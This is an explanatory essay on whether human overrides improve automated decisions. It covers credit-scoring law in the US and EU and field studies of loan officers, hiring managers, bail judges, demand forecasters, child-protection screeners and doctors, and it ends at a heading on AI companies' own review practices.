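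The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's national banks. Its 2021 booklet for examiners, *Retail Lending*, still lists a borrower's "financial capacity and character" as the most important things to consider. But the booklet defines creditworthiness by reliable income, a history of responsible performance and enough money to repay. Banks can now judge most of what they mean by character from a payment record.

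### "Judgmental" lending in American law

Congress banned credit discrimination by sex and marital status in 1974, and added race, age and other grounds in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the law, divides methods of evaluating applicants into two kinds. A scoring system counts as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if its makers compared creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, used accepted statistical methods, and keep checking that it still predicts repayment. The regulation calls every other method "judgmental".

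In law, the second category, judgmental systems, covers every system outside the first, whether or not anyone exercises judgment. It includes a computer that applies an unvalidated scorecard, but not a clerk who adds up points from a validated one, because the clerk is using a scoring system.

A validated system may use age as a predictor, as long as it does not count age against applicants aged 62 or over. In a judgmental system, the lender may consider age only to work out something relevant to repayment, such as whether the applicant will retire before the loan ends. Lawmakers let a tested formula use a sensitive fact more freely than a loan officer could. Europe's GDPR takes nearly the opposite approach, adding safeguards when no person takes part in the decision.

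Lenders must also give specific reasons for a refusal. These must be factors in the score if the applicant failed it, or factors the officer considered if the applicant passed and the officer then refused. The lender therefore has to know whether the score or the officer caused the refusal, which many organizations with human reviewers could not easily say. But Regulation B does not require a person to take part in the decision.

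### Exceptions, thin files and the gray zone

In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from American lenders, introduced software to assess applications. Applications it did not approve went to a human underwriter, an early case of deferral. The underwriter might accept rent receipts from someone with a thin credit file, or make sense of a self-employed person's irregular income. In 2002 researchers at Freddie Mac, which had an interest in the conclusion, reported that its software predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters, and that this allowed lenders to approve more applicants, especially from underserved groups.

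Car lenders made a similar change. In *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009) estimated that automated scoring raised a large company's profit by about $1,000 a loan. Roughly half came from screening out high-risk borrowers and half from offering safer borrowers larger or more generous loans. But companies often reorganize in other ways when they adopt scoring, so a before-and-after comparison can overstate the scores' effect.

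Applications from people with little or no credit history ("thin files") no longer automatically go to a person. According to the OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a bank may use seven scorecards, including one built for these applicants. Some lenders also look at cash flow in an applicant's bank account. Small banks with few loans still tend to treat a score as one input among many, but most large banks automatically approve applicants with high scores and reject those with low ones. They send borderline cases to an underwriter, which is called a "gray zone" strategy.

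Whether this is a good use of an underwriter depends on what the underwriter can find out. Applicants right at the cutoff in the earlier example have a 10% chance of default, so lending to them earns nothing on average. If a phone call to the employer let the underwriter divide them into equal groups with a 5% and a 15% chance, lending only to the first group would earn $500 a loan, or $250 for each application reviewed. For applicants with a 2% chance of default, dividing them into 1% and 3% groups would change nothing, since the lender would approve both.

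Borderline applications are the right ones to review if the underwriter can get new facts instead of just rereading the file. When applicants appeal, they supply new facts themselves.

### Approving below the cutoff, refusing above it

A loan officer makes a low-side override by approving an applicant whose score is below the cutoff, and a high-side override by refusing one who passed. The officer usually records a reason code, such as "large savings balance" or "could not verify income", so that the bank can count the reasons and see how the loans turn out. Banks also commonly limit the number of overrides of each kind.

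An officer who makes a low-side override approves an applicant below the cutoff, judging them a better risk than their score indicates. The OCC recommends comparing these loans with those that only just passed. If officers choose well, their overrides should go bad no more often. The OCC warns that overrides often perform worse. In an example in its booklet, 8% of loans with scores from 625 to 649 went bad, compared with 5% of those from 650 to 674. If the cutoff were 650, the officers who approved the lower group would have been too optimistic.

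The bank has no such test for high-side overrides, so it can only count them and look at the reasons. An officer's unwise approvals therefore appear in the accounts as losses, but unwise refusals don't appear at all. A bank that judges its officers by this record will tend to make them too cautious.

A bank can also learn from overrides what its model lacks. If officers keep approving applicants because of savings that the scorecard leaves out, and those borrowers repay, the bank can add savings to the scorecard. The officers then have less reason to override it, and their good judgment can gradually become unnecessary, at least when it depends on facts the bank can record.

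In 1997 guidance, the OCC, a US bank regulator, told banks to review "the performance of overrides". The federal bank regulators withdrew that guidance in April 2026, along with their main 2011 guidance on models, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The OCC still listed the card-lending booklet in August 2026, though the booklet's footnotes cite the withdrawn guidance.

The replacement is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the three main federal bank regulators issued together. They recommend comparing a model's outputs with what later happened ("outcomes analysis") and continuing to monitor the model as customers and markets change. Where a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, they suggest using outcomes to test that judgment too. The guidance does not mention overrides by name. It is meant mainly for banks with more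 than $30 billion in assets, does not cover generative AI, and is not enforceable, although regulators can act against unsafe practices. A large bank that follows it sensibly would track its overrides, even though regulators no longer specifically tell it to.

### Do complicated loans need a person?

The largest test of human underwriting comes from car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied one of the ten biggest American car lenders, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application, with equal chances, to the machine or its human underwriters. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

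Profit was 26.4% on the loans that people underwrote and 2.7 percentage points higher on those the machine underwrote. The machine's borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, although they paid interest rates 0.44 points higher. The table shows how much more profit the machine's loans made, in percentage points, for each quarter of borrowers.

| Borrowers ranked by | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
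|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Debt payments relative to income | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The machine's lead was largest for borrowers with poor credit scores or heavy debts, whom a manager might well have reserved for an experienced underwriter. Jansen and colleagues also measured each loan's complexity by how far off a forecast of default was likely to be. In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, human underwriters' results got much worse, while the machine's stayed fairly stable. Reserving the complex loans for people would therefore have been a mistake at this lender.

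The underwriters had little chance to show what else people can do. Customers applied through dealerships, so underwriters probably learned few facts that the machine lacked. The lender also gave them guidelines on how to value factors such as income and credit score, according to an appendix by Jansen and colleagues. The profit figures are averages per loan, and a lender that charges more may lose customers, so higher profit per loan does not necessarily mean higher total profit. Part of the machine's advantage also came at the borrowers' expense.

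### Facts that are not in the file

Suppliers who let business customers pay later often know things about them that no credit agency does, because they deliver the goods and hear the customers' excuses for late payment. One supplier had recorded a customer's promise to pay eventually because "you were cool enough to give us 45 day terms from the get-go".

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested whether such knowledge helps. They worked with Credit2B, a company whose model scores business customers from 0 to 100 and recommends how much credit to give each one. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers got an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, with instructions to use it to apply their own expertise and private information. The other suppliers saw only the recommendation.

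The suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and did not lend more overall. Over the next two months, the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell 13% more for them than for the other suppliers. Nearly all the improvement came from private companies with no Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones that had an account.

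Costello and colleagues infer that the model was already using unconventional public data, so suppliers had an advantage only with very obscure firms. This is plausible, though companies without social media accounts may differ in other ways too. The researchers did not register in advance which groups they would compare, and two months is a short time to judge credit. Suppliers without the slider could often depart from the recommendation too, so the experiment measured the value of more discretion rather than comparing people with a machine. The experiment is still good evidence that people who deal with a borrower can improve a model's decision.

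*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese lender to small businesses that handed loan decisions to an AI model and later brought people back. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and the model decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Then a cap on interest rates stopped the lender from charging risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults. The model rejected so many applicants that the business struggled to grow, so the company hired new officers to make the final decision.

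The model uses more than 20,000 variables. After it makes a recommendation, an officer typically meets online for half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application. The company restored this step because it faced a price cap and wanted to grow, and there is no sign that it had found the model's predictions poor.

Chen and colleagues compared the profit on loans that loan officers approved in 2024 with an estimate of what they would have earned on the AI's terms. The officers lowered profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent, but raised it in 52% of cases. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans.

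Officers added more value when their notes contained what economists call soft information, which is hard to put into numbers or hard for others to verify. Examples were details of the firm's supply chain, whether relatives would help with repayment, and the explanation for a lawsuit. Soft information helped most when officers overrode a recommended refusal. Officers did worse on complicated applications, such as those from borrowers who also had loans elsewhere or worked in an industry the officer did not know. They also did slightly worse at the busiest hours and just before dinner.

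These are correlations, and the data do not include applicants whom the officers refused. The profit from following the AI is also hypothetical, especially for loans it would not have made. Still, the officers' weakness on complicated cases matches the car-loan results, even though these officers could see the AI's advice. An older study by Liu, of more than 30,000 loans at another Chinese lender, may explain why. According to Chen and colleagues, it found that officers used fewer of the available facts than a machine-learning model did and gave too much weight to the most conspicuous ones. A half-hour interview can reveal why a firm is being sued, but it doesn't make the officer better at weighing the other facts.

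### Pressure to make the loan

Some of the human errors had little to do with prediction. The car lender put restrictions on high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Its underwriters were competing with other lenders for each loan, and Jansen and colleagues found that they offered good terms to risky customers just below that line to win more business. Among loans just below 125%, the default rate after three years was 8 percentage points (38%) lower when the machine had done the underwriting.

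Competition also changed how suppliers used the slider. When a customer bought from many suppliers, extra discretion made late payment more common, according to Costello and colleagues. But orders to suppliers with the slider also grew 68% more than orders to the others. The data do not show whether the same customers placed those orders. If they did, a supplier might reasonably have accepted some late bills to win the sales. The model predicted only whether a customer would pay on time, while the supplier also decided what counted as a good outcome.

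The finding that discretion did harm here comes from the working paper. The abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), mentions only that the effects were more pronounced in competitive markets, so the harm is less certain than the overall benefit.

At the Chinese lender, officers earned less for the company when they had personal ties to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were deciding at the end of a Friday with a weekly target to meet. In July 2024 the company began explicitly counting defaults when it evaluated officers. After that, soft information helped more, and personal ties and Friday deadlines reduced earnings less. But having approved fewer loans than colleagues did not become less harmful, and complicated applications caused more trouble, perhaps because officers had more to think about. A lender that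 wants better overrides may have to change what it rewards officers for as well as which cases they review.

### Committees that expect a score

A score can also change how people work before they see it. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran an experiment with BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes loans averaging less than $1,300 to very small firms. These firms have no audited accounts, so loan officers collect the figures themselves. An officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal.

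A committee that includes the officer and the branch manager then considers the application. If it can't decide, it refers the case to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information, and both cost the bank money. In a four-month pilot at eight branches, the researchers randomly assigned applications to three procedures:

1. The committee decided without a score, as usual.
2. The committee saw the score while it was deciding.
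3. The committee made a first decision without the score, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards and could then change its mind.

When committees saw a score, the share of applications they left undecided fell by more than 40%. They also spent more time on each application, especially on difficult ones such as requests for larger amounts. Under the third procedure, three-quarters of the improvement came before anyone had seen the score, and committees almost never changed their first decision.

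The score used only facts already in the file, so it could not have added any information about the restaurant. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that it worked mainly by giving committee members a reason to make better use of what they knew. They can't identify the exact motive. Members may have wanted to look like good evaluators, or felt safer making a decision with a number to back it up.

Branches that introduced scores also had fewer defaults and more profitable loans than comparable branches, which suggests that committees did not simply defer to the score and ignore what the officer had seen. BancaMia's officers had gathered nearly all the information themselves, so the result may not apply to a lender whose staff only read files. The result supports having reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, as some researchers have proposed for radiologists. This arrangement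 is also close to the Fitts report's suggestion that machines should monitor people.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

These studies measured profit and repayment, and don't show whether people or machines discriminate more. Jansen and colleagues cite earlier research in which algorithmic lenders discriminated less than traditional ones. The emergency loans that the US government guaranteed for small businesses during the pandemic allow a particularly clear comparison, because lenders bore no risk of default and so had no financial reason to avoid any group. The economist Sabrina Howell and her colleagues found that banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their loan processing.

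Automating credit decisions removes the loan officer's prejudice but does not guarantee equal treatment, because a model can learn from data that reflect past inequality. Economists led by Andreas Fuster calculated that replacing a simpler statistical model with machine learning would benefit Black and Hispanic mortgage borrowers less often than white and Asian ones.

Overrides can bring prejudice back into an automated process. If officers make more exceptions for white applicants with low scores than for Black applicants with the same scores, the lending can be discriminatory even if the scorecard is fair. The OCC warns that too many overrides may be a sign of such discrimination.

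Human review can also make lending fairer. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations instead of automatically accepting them. Overall, the evidence suggests that automation has reduced bias more often than it has increased it, but that the effect depends on the model and on who gets exceptions.

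### When the score is the decision

Many lenders buy their scores from an outside agency, so it can be unclear whether the lender or the agency makes the decision. In Germany, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it delete anything incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

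The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument on December 7, 2023. It ruled that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score to decide whether to make a contract, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumers a loan when their score was poor.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection that would leave applicants without an explanation of their score. If only the bank's final step counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision. The bank would have to explain it but couldn't, because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

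The ruling makes a human signature at the bank much less useful as a legal safeguard. Suppose a bank employee signs every decision and departs from the score in only 5 of 1,000 cases. The Court did not set a percentage, but the bank would struggle to deny that it draws strongly on the score. The employee's signature would not prevent the agency's score from counting as an automated decision, so the agency would need one of Article 22's exceptions and would have to provide the safeguards that go with it.

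An oversight duty at the credit agency would do more to correct errors in the data than one at the bank. If SCHUFA, the German credit agency, has confused an applicant with someone of the same name who doesn't pay their debts, its staff can correct the record, and every later lender will see the right score. A bank employee can at best make an exception for one loan. An oversight duty at the bank is better suited to facts that the agency never collects, such as a new job.

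The ruling could also lead a bank to encourage its staff to override scores more often, to show that it does not draw strongly on them. At a lender like the one in the car-loan experiment, that could increase defaults. Staff would need real information to act on, and the bank would need to check whether their overrides were any good.

In February 2025, in a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract, the Court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a credit agency used their data to reach the result. An agency can't refuse to explain simply by claiming a trade secret. If it makes that claim, a regulator or court has to weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

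The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. This covers individuals, not companies, so much business lending falls outside it, and some simple traditional scorecards may not count as AI. The Act's oversight requirements will apply to credit scoring from December 2, 2027. They leave open whether the overseer should work at the credit agency or at the bank. An agency that builds and runs its own model may have duties as both its supplier and its user.

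The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive should get borrowers help from a person sooner. National rules implementing it were due to apply from November 20, 2026. If a lender assesses an applicant by automated processing, the applicant can ask for a person to explain the assessment, listen to their side and review the decision. A bank employee reviewing the decision can take account of a pay rise straight away, but would have to ask the credit agency to correct a mistake in its score.

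## What overrides have added in courts, hiring, forecasting and clinics

A recent pay rise that a credit agency hasn't recorded is a good reason to overrule its score, just as a broken leg is a good reason to overrule a formula that predicts someone will go to the cinema. The second example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. According to the reference article *Paul Meehl*, the broken leg justifies the override because it is an objective fact, easy to establish and closely tied to staying at home. Meehl thought mental health professionals rarely have evidence that clear, and so can rarely, if ever, set aside a valid formula.

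Organizations that keep a human reviewer usually assume that broken legs, meaning decisive facts the machine doesn't account for, are common enough to make the review worthwhile, and that reviewers can tell them from hunches. Researchers have tested these assumptions in several kinds of work by looking at what happened after people overruled a machine, a test or a statistical forecast.

### Formulas against clinicians

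Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with a formula's. "Clinical" prediction means a person weighs the facts in their head, and "statistical" prediction means an equation or table combines them. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every study, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

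People who have more information than a formula don't always predict better than it does. In a 1943 study, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors' predictions of first-year grades with those from an equation that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades. The counselors had both of these, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

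A 1941 study of electroshock therapy suggests that what experts notice is more useful when a fixed rule weighs it. The rule, a 30-item scale, correctly predicted the result for 90% of the patients who went into remission, while psychiatrists did so for 52%. Many of the items were vague impressions of the kind psychiatrists routinely form when they examine a patient.

Grove later gathered 136 such studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64 of them, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. A gap counted as clear if it was about as large as 60% right against 50%. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, and their training and experience made little or no difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reports that the formulas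 were about 10% more accurate on average. The eight studies that favored the experts had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and the experts' extra information.

This is strong evidence against having experts make every prediction without a formula, but weaker evidence about overrides, because the studies compared experts with a formula instead of letting them see its answer and override it occasionally. Grove also left out comparisons in which experts could decline to predict the hardest cases while the formula had to predict them all. That was fair for comparing accuracy, but it means the analysis can't show how well experts do when they choose their cases.

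### Hiring managers who overruled a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied hiring managers who saw the machine's answer, at 15 companies that hired for a simple service job similar to data entry or call-center work. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they liked.

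The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Half the workers left within about three months, after the company had paid for several weeks of training. Introducing the test lengthened stays by just over 25%, so it contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one from the same pool went unhired. They divided each manager's exceptions by the largest number the applicant pool allowed, since a manager with only green applicants can't make any. The average was 22%. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test didn't measure, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

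Among 445 managers, those who made one standard deviation more exceptions to the hiring test hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about a quarter at locations with an average number of exceptions, but the estimates imply a gain of only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above average.

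Managers might have been accepting shorter stays to get faster workers. The researchers had data on output per hour at six of the companies and found no sign that exceptions raised it, though the estimates were imprecise. They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens and yellows who had lost out to a red applicant stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than the red applicant. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that difference could be due to chance.

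The records didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where every green applicant turned the job down. The result held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. The researchers didn't assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so the study can't show exactly what would happen if a company banned them. Some managers may also have had good reasons for their exceptions that don't show up in the average results.

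The job was also simple, and people did it alone. Managers generally didn't supervise the workers they had hired, so they had few chances to discover their hiring mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' private impressions may be more useful in skilled work. They cite a study by Li and Agha in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals knew things that CVs and other measures did not capture.

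### Bail judges, and the few who beat the algorithm

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

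A judge may overrule the algorithm because she predicts differently or because she is willing to accept more risk. To separate these reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the city had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm's designers only in being more lenient would match the algorithm on this test.

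Like lenders with refused applicants, Angelova and colleagues faced the selective labels problem, because nobody could see how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers used these lenient judges' results to estimate how the defendants jailed by other judges would have behaved. The problem is easier to solve when many people of varying strictness handle similar cases.

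An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than a lottery with the same release rate, although the margin of error is wide, from about 41% to 97%. The estimates also imply that if everyone had been released, 14.7% would have missed court or been arrested again, compared with 15.9% of the people judges did release, which suggests that the jailed defendants were, if anything, less risky than the released ones.

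The other 10%, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm. This was probably more than luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. The estimates for individual judges were too rough to identify the six, so the researchers divided the judges into those very likely to be worse than the algorithm and the rest, whom they called high-skill.

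The high-skill judges didn't overrule the algorithm any less often. Nor did they differ reliably in experience, sex, race, party or legal training, though former police officers were less likely to be among them. Both groups treated the facts in the algorithm's formula in nearly the same way. They differed in how they used everything else:

- Low-skill judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, which did little to predict trouble. They were easier on those whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict it.
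- In a survey, low-skill judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and high-skill judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.
- When an unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, low-skill judges became about 5.6 percentage points less likely to release the people who came before them next. High-skill judges hardly changed.

Both groups had a little off-record information, but only one used it well. Judges generally decided from a written report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A judge who had time to question the defendant might learn more, or might just form a stronger impression, as Sarbin's counselors may have done.

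Angelova and colleagues take the results as a reason to learn from the best judges and constrain the worst. A city would find this hard to do fairly if it couldn't reliably tell which judges were best and which were worst. Improving the algorithm would be easier. A more sophisticated algorithm using the same facts would have outperformed an estimated 95% of the judges.

### A trial in which the judge did better

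The statistician Eli Ben-Michael and co-workers found contrary evidence in a Wisconsin trial that randomized whether the judge saw a risk assessment before deciding on cash bail. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. But always following the algorithm's recommendation, or letting a large language model decide, would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge.

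The two studies tested different things, which may explain much of the conflict between their results. Angelova's team had the algorithm release defendants at the same rate as each judge, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael's team tested the algorithm's actual recommendations, including its cutoff for recommending bail. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend bail too often. The studies also used different algorithms, courts and definitions of a mistake.

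The Wisconsin result is a good reason not to replace that judge with that algorithm. It is weaker evidence that the judge is a good reviewer of the algorithm, because the judge's decisions were about as accurate without seeing its assessment.

### What the recommendation does to the judge

Judges also have reasons unrelated to the defendant to follow or reject a recommendation. If a released defendant commits a murder, a judge who followed the algorithm has some protection from blame that a judge who overruled it lacks. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation may have changed the consequences a judge could face for a decision.

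Elections give judges a stronger incentive to avoid one visible kind of mistake, but not to predict well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and soon returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests changed very little.

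### Sales forecasts: large corrections and small ones

Companies that make or sell goods have to forecast demand for each product. Software usually makes the first forecast from past sales, and staff then adjust it. Sales figures soon show whether an override made the forecast more accurate.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food company, a cleaning-products maker and a retailer, all based in Britain. The three manufacturers adjusted most of their forecasts. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper on the same project, gives the shares as 63%, 92% and 61%.

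At the manufacturers, the adjustments cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Most of the improvement came from large adjustments. Small ones achieved little, and a later journal article, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), reports that they often did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a large change takes nerve. A forecaster who doubles a forecast will have to explain it if sales don't follow, so she probably knows about a promotion or a big order. Someone who changes it by 2% may only want to show that they have looked at it.

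Lowering a forecast improved it much more than raising it did, and more than a third of the increases should have been cuts. The likely cause is optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. If the manufacturers had allowed staff only to lower forecasts, their adjustments would have reduced the average error by over 20 points instead of 3.6. A company can't realistically ban increases, because it would run out of stock during promotions, but it could ask for better evidence before accepting an increase.

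When the retailer's staff raised a forecast, the average error doubled, from 32% to 65%. But they were often choosing a stock level high enough that the shop would rarely run out, rather than predicting sales. This was a judgment about what counts as a good outcome, and measuring it as a prediction made the staff look incompetent. Still, nobody at the retailer had decided how often it was acceptable to run out, and managers elsewhere in the company could easily mistake the adjusted number for a forecast.

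Staff kept tinkering with forecasts despite getting quick feedback. None of the companies kept useful records of why staff had made each adjustment, so they couldn't learn which reasons were good. Even clear feedback may not stop people from making adjustments. Fildes and colleagues describe a 1995 laboratory study by Lim and O'Connor in which people went on adjusting forecasts while a display showed them that doing so was costing them money.

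Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a field experiment at an American car-parts retailer, where merchants could override a tool that decided what to stock. The overrides reduced profits overall. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered them on mature and declining ones. A tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new product, while a merchant may know which cars are about to need the part. For an old product, years of sales figures already contain most of what the merchant knows.

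### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-protection hotline decide which reports to investigate. A model gives them a risk score based on public records about the family. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores for a time, and Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this to study whether staff would notice the errors.

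Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard or read the caller's account, which the score did not include. They could also look at the family's history themselves, so a low score for a family with a long record of serious reports would have looked odd.

This is one of the clearest cases of people catching a machine's mistakes in real work, and it is a warning to any agency that wants to act on scores automatically. But the study measured whether screeners followed the scores, not whether children were safer as a result. Calculation errors are also unusually easy to see, and a score that is correctly calculated from the records but wrong about the family is much harder for a screener to spot.

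### Doctors who depart from the rule

Doctors sometimes override written guidelines, and Angelova and colleagues cite two studies of this with different implications. Abaluck and co-workers studied guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The differences between patients that they could measure did not justify most of the departures, and many doctors' choices were no better than random. Finkelstein and co-workers found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do. Doctors may know when a guideline doesn't fit, or they may just be overconfident.

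Neither study involved a machine, but *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar problem in which doctors often reject correct AI suggestions that contradict their first impression and accept wrong ones that agree with it. Such an override depends on the order in which the doctor saw things, not on anything the doctor knows about the patient. The emergency doctors in Alur and colleagues' study, by contrast, picked out patients who needed care from pairs that looked identical on the checklist.

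### The average over 106 experiments

The broadest evidence on combining people and machines comes from a 2024 meta-analysis in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone, though they usually did better than people alone. A company that compares its staff with and without AI can therefore see an improvement and still get worse results than the AI would achieve by itself.

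In decision tasks, where people choose among set options such as diagnoses, combining people and machines lowered performance. The combination did significantly better in creation tasks, such as writing text or making images. The average result there was a gain, but it was not clearly different from zero, and only a small share of the experiments involved creation. Most oversight duties are decision tasks, because the reviewer has to approve or reject something.

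Whether combining people and machines helped also depended on which performed better alone, with gains when people were better and losses when the machine was. One explanation is that people who outperform the machine are better at judging when it is right. If this pattern holds, human review will more often lower accuracy as machines improve, unless organizations change how they use that review.

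Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the experiments behind these averages used simple classifiers and predate the leading language models. The results also varied enormously, and nearly 98% of that variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

Later work with language models doesn't overturn the finding about decisions. In the 2024 diagnosis experiment with GPT-4, doctors who could use the model scored well below the model alone. GPT-4's successors are much more capable, so if the pattern above holds, it is now harder for reviewers to add accuracy by second-guessing a model's answer, unless they know something the model was never told.

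### What separated useful overrides from harmful ones

| Who overrode | What they knew that the machine didn't | How they learned the result | What the overrides did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring managers | Interviews and résumés | Rarely, as they didn't supervise the hires | Went with shorter stays |
| Bail judges | Details in a written report | The next case often went to another judge | Made results worse for about 90% of judges |
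| Sales forecasters | Promotions, prices, customers' plans | Monthly sales, but no useful record of reasons | Helped when large or downward |
| Merchants | Prospects for newer products | Sales and profits | Raised profit on growing products only |
| Hotline screeners | The caller's account | Slowly, if at all | Went against wrong scores more than right ones |

Off-record information appears in every row, including those where overrides did harm, so having it is not enough to make an override useful. The useful information resembled Meehl's broken leg. A planned promotion, for example, is a definite fact that has a large effect on sales and that the software has no record of. An impression from an interview is neither definite nor strongly predictive. A missing telephone number is definite, but it is a weak predictor of whether someone will turn up in court.

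At least in forecasting, the size of a correction roughly indicates which kind of information lies behind it. A bail judge can't make a small override, because the defendant is either released or not, so the decision doesn't show whether the judge had a strong reason or a faint preference. Asking judges for a written reason would be a substitute, and Fildes and Goodwin advise forecasters not to adjust anything without one. An organization could then check which reasons turn out to be right, as banks can with their reason codes.

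Feedback probably helps people who want to improve and know what to change, but the forecasters had plenty of it and kept tinkering. The evidence on incentives is thinner. Voters mostly punished one kind of error, and election pressure made judges more cautious but no more accurate. When the Chinese lender began counting defaults, it was rewarding the result it wanted, and its officers made better use of their private knowledge.

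A duty to oversee a machine is misplaced if the same effort would improve results more somewhere else. Harmful overrides alone don't show this, so a study has to compare at least two places where the effort could go. The hiring and bail studies mainly show that people overruled the machine badly. Angelova and colleagues compare judges with one another, which helps show who should have discretion but not which cases need a human. The Wisconsin trial tested whether to replace the judge, and the hotline study tested whether screeners resist errors. The meta-analysis compares kinds of task, but the people and machines differ between experiments.

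The merchants and the forecasters come closer to showing a misplaced duty, because in both cases the same people did well with some products and badly with others. Merchants lost the company money when they worked on mature products, and they could have spent that time on growing ones. In the forecasting study, the drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at such meetings adjust more of the forecasts they see early on, then get tired and accept the rest. A company could test for a misplaced duty directly by dropping the small adjustments for a random half of its products and having staff spend the time finding out about promotions and large orders.

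## AI companies: which of their own work people still review

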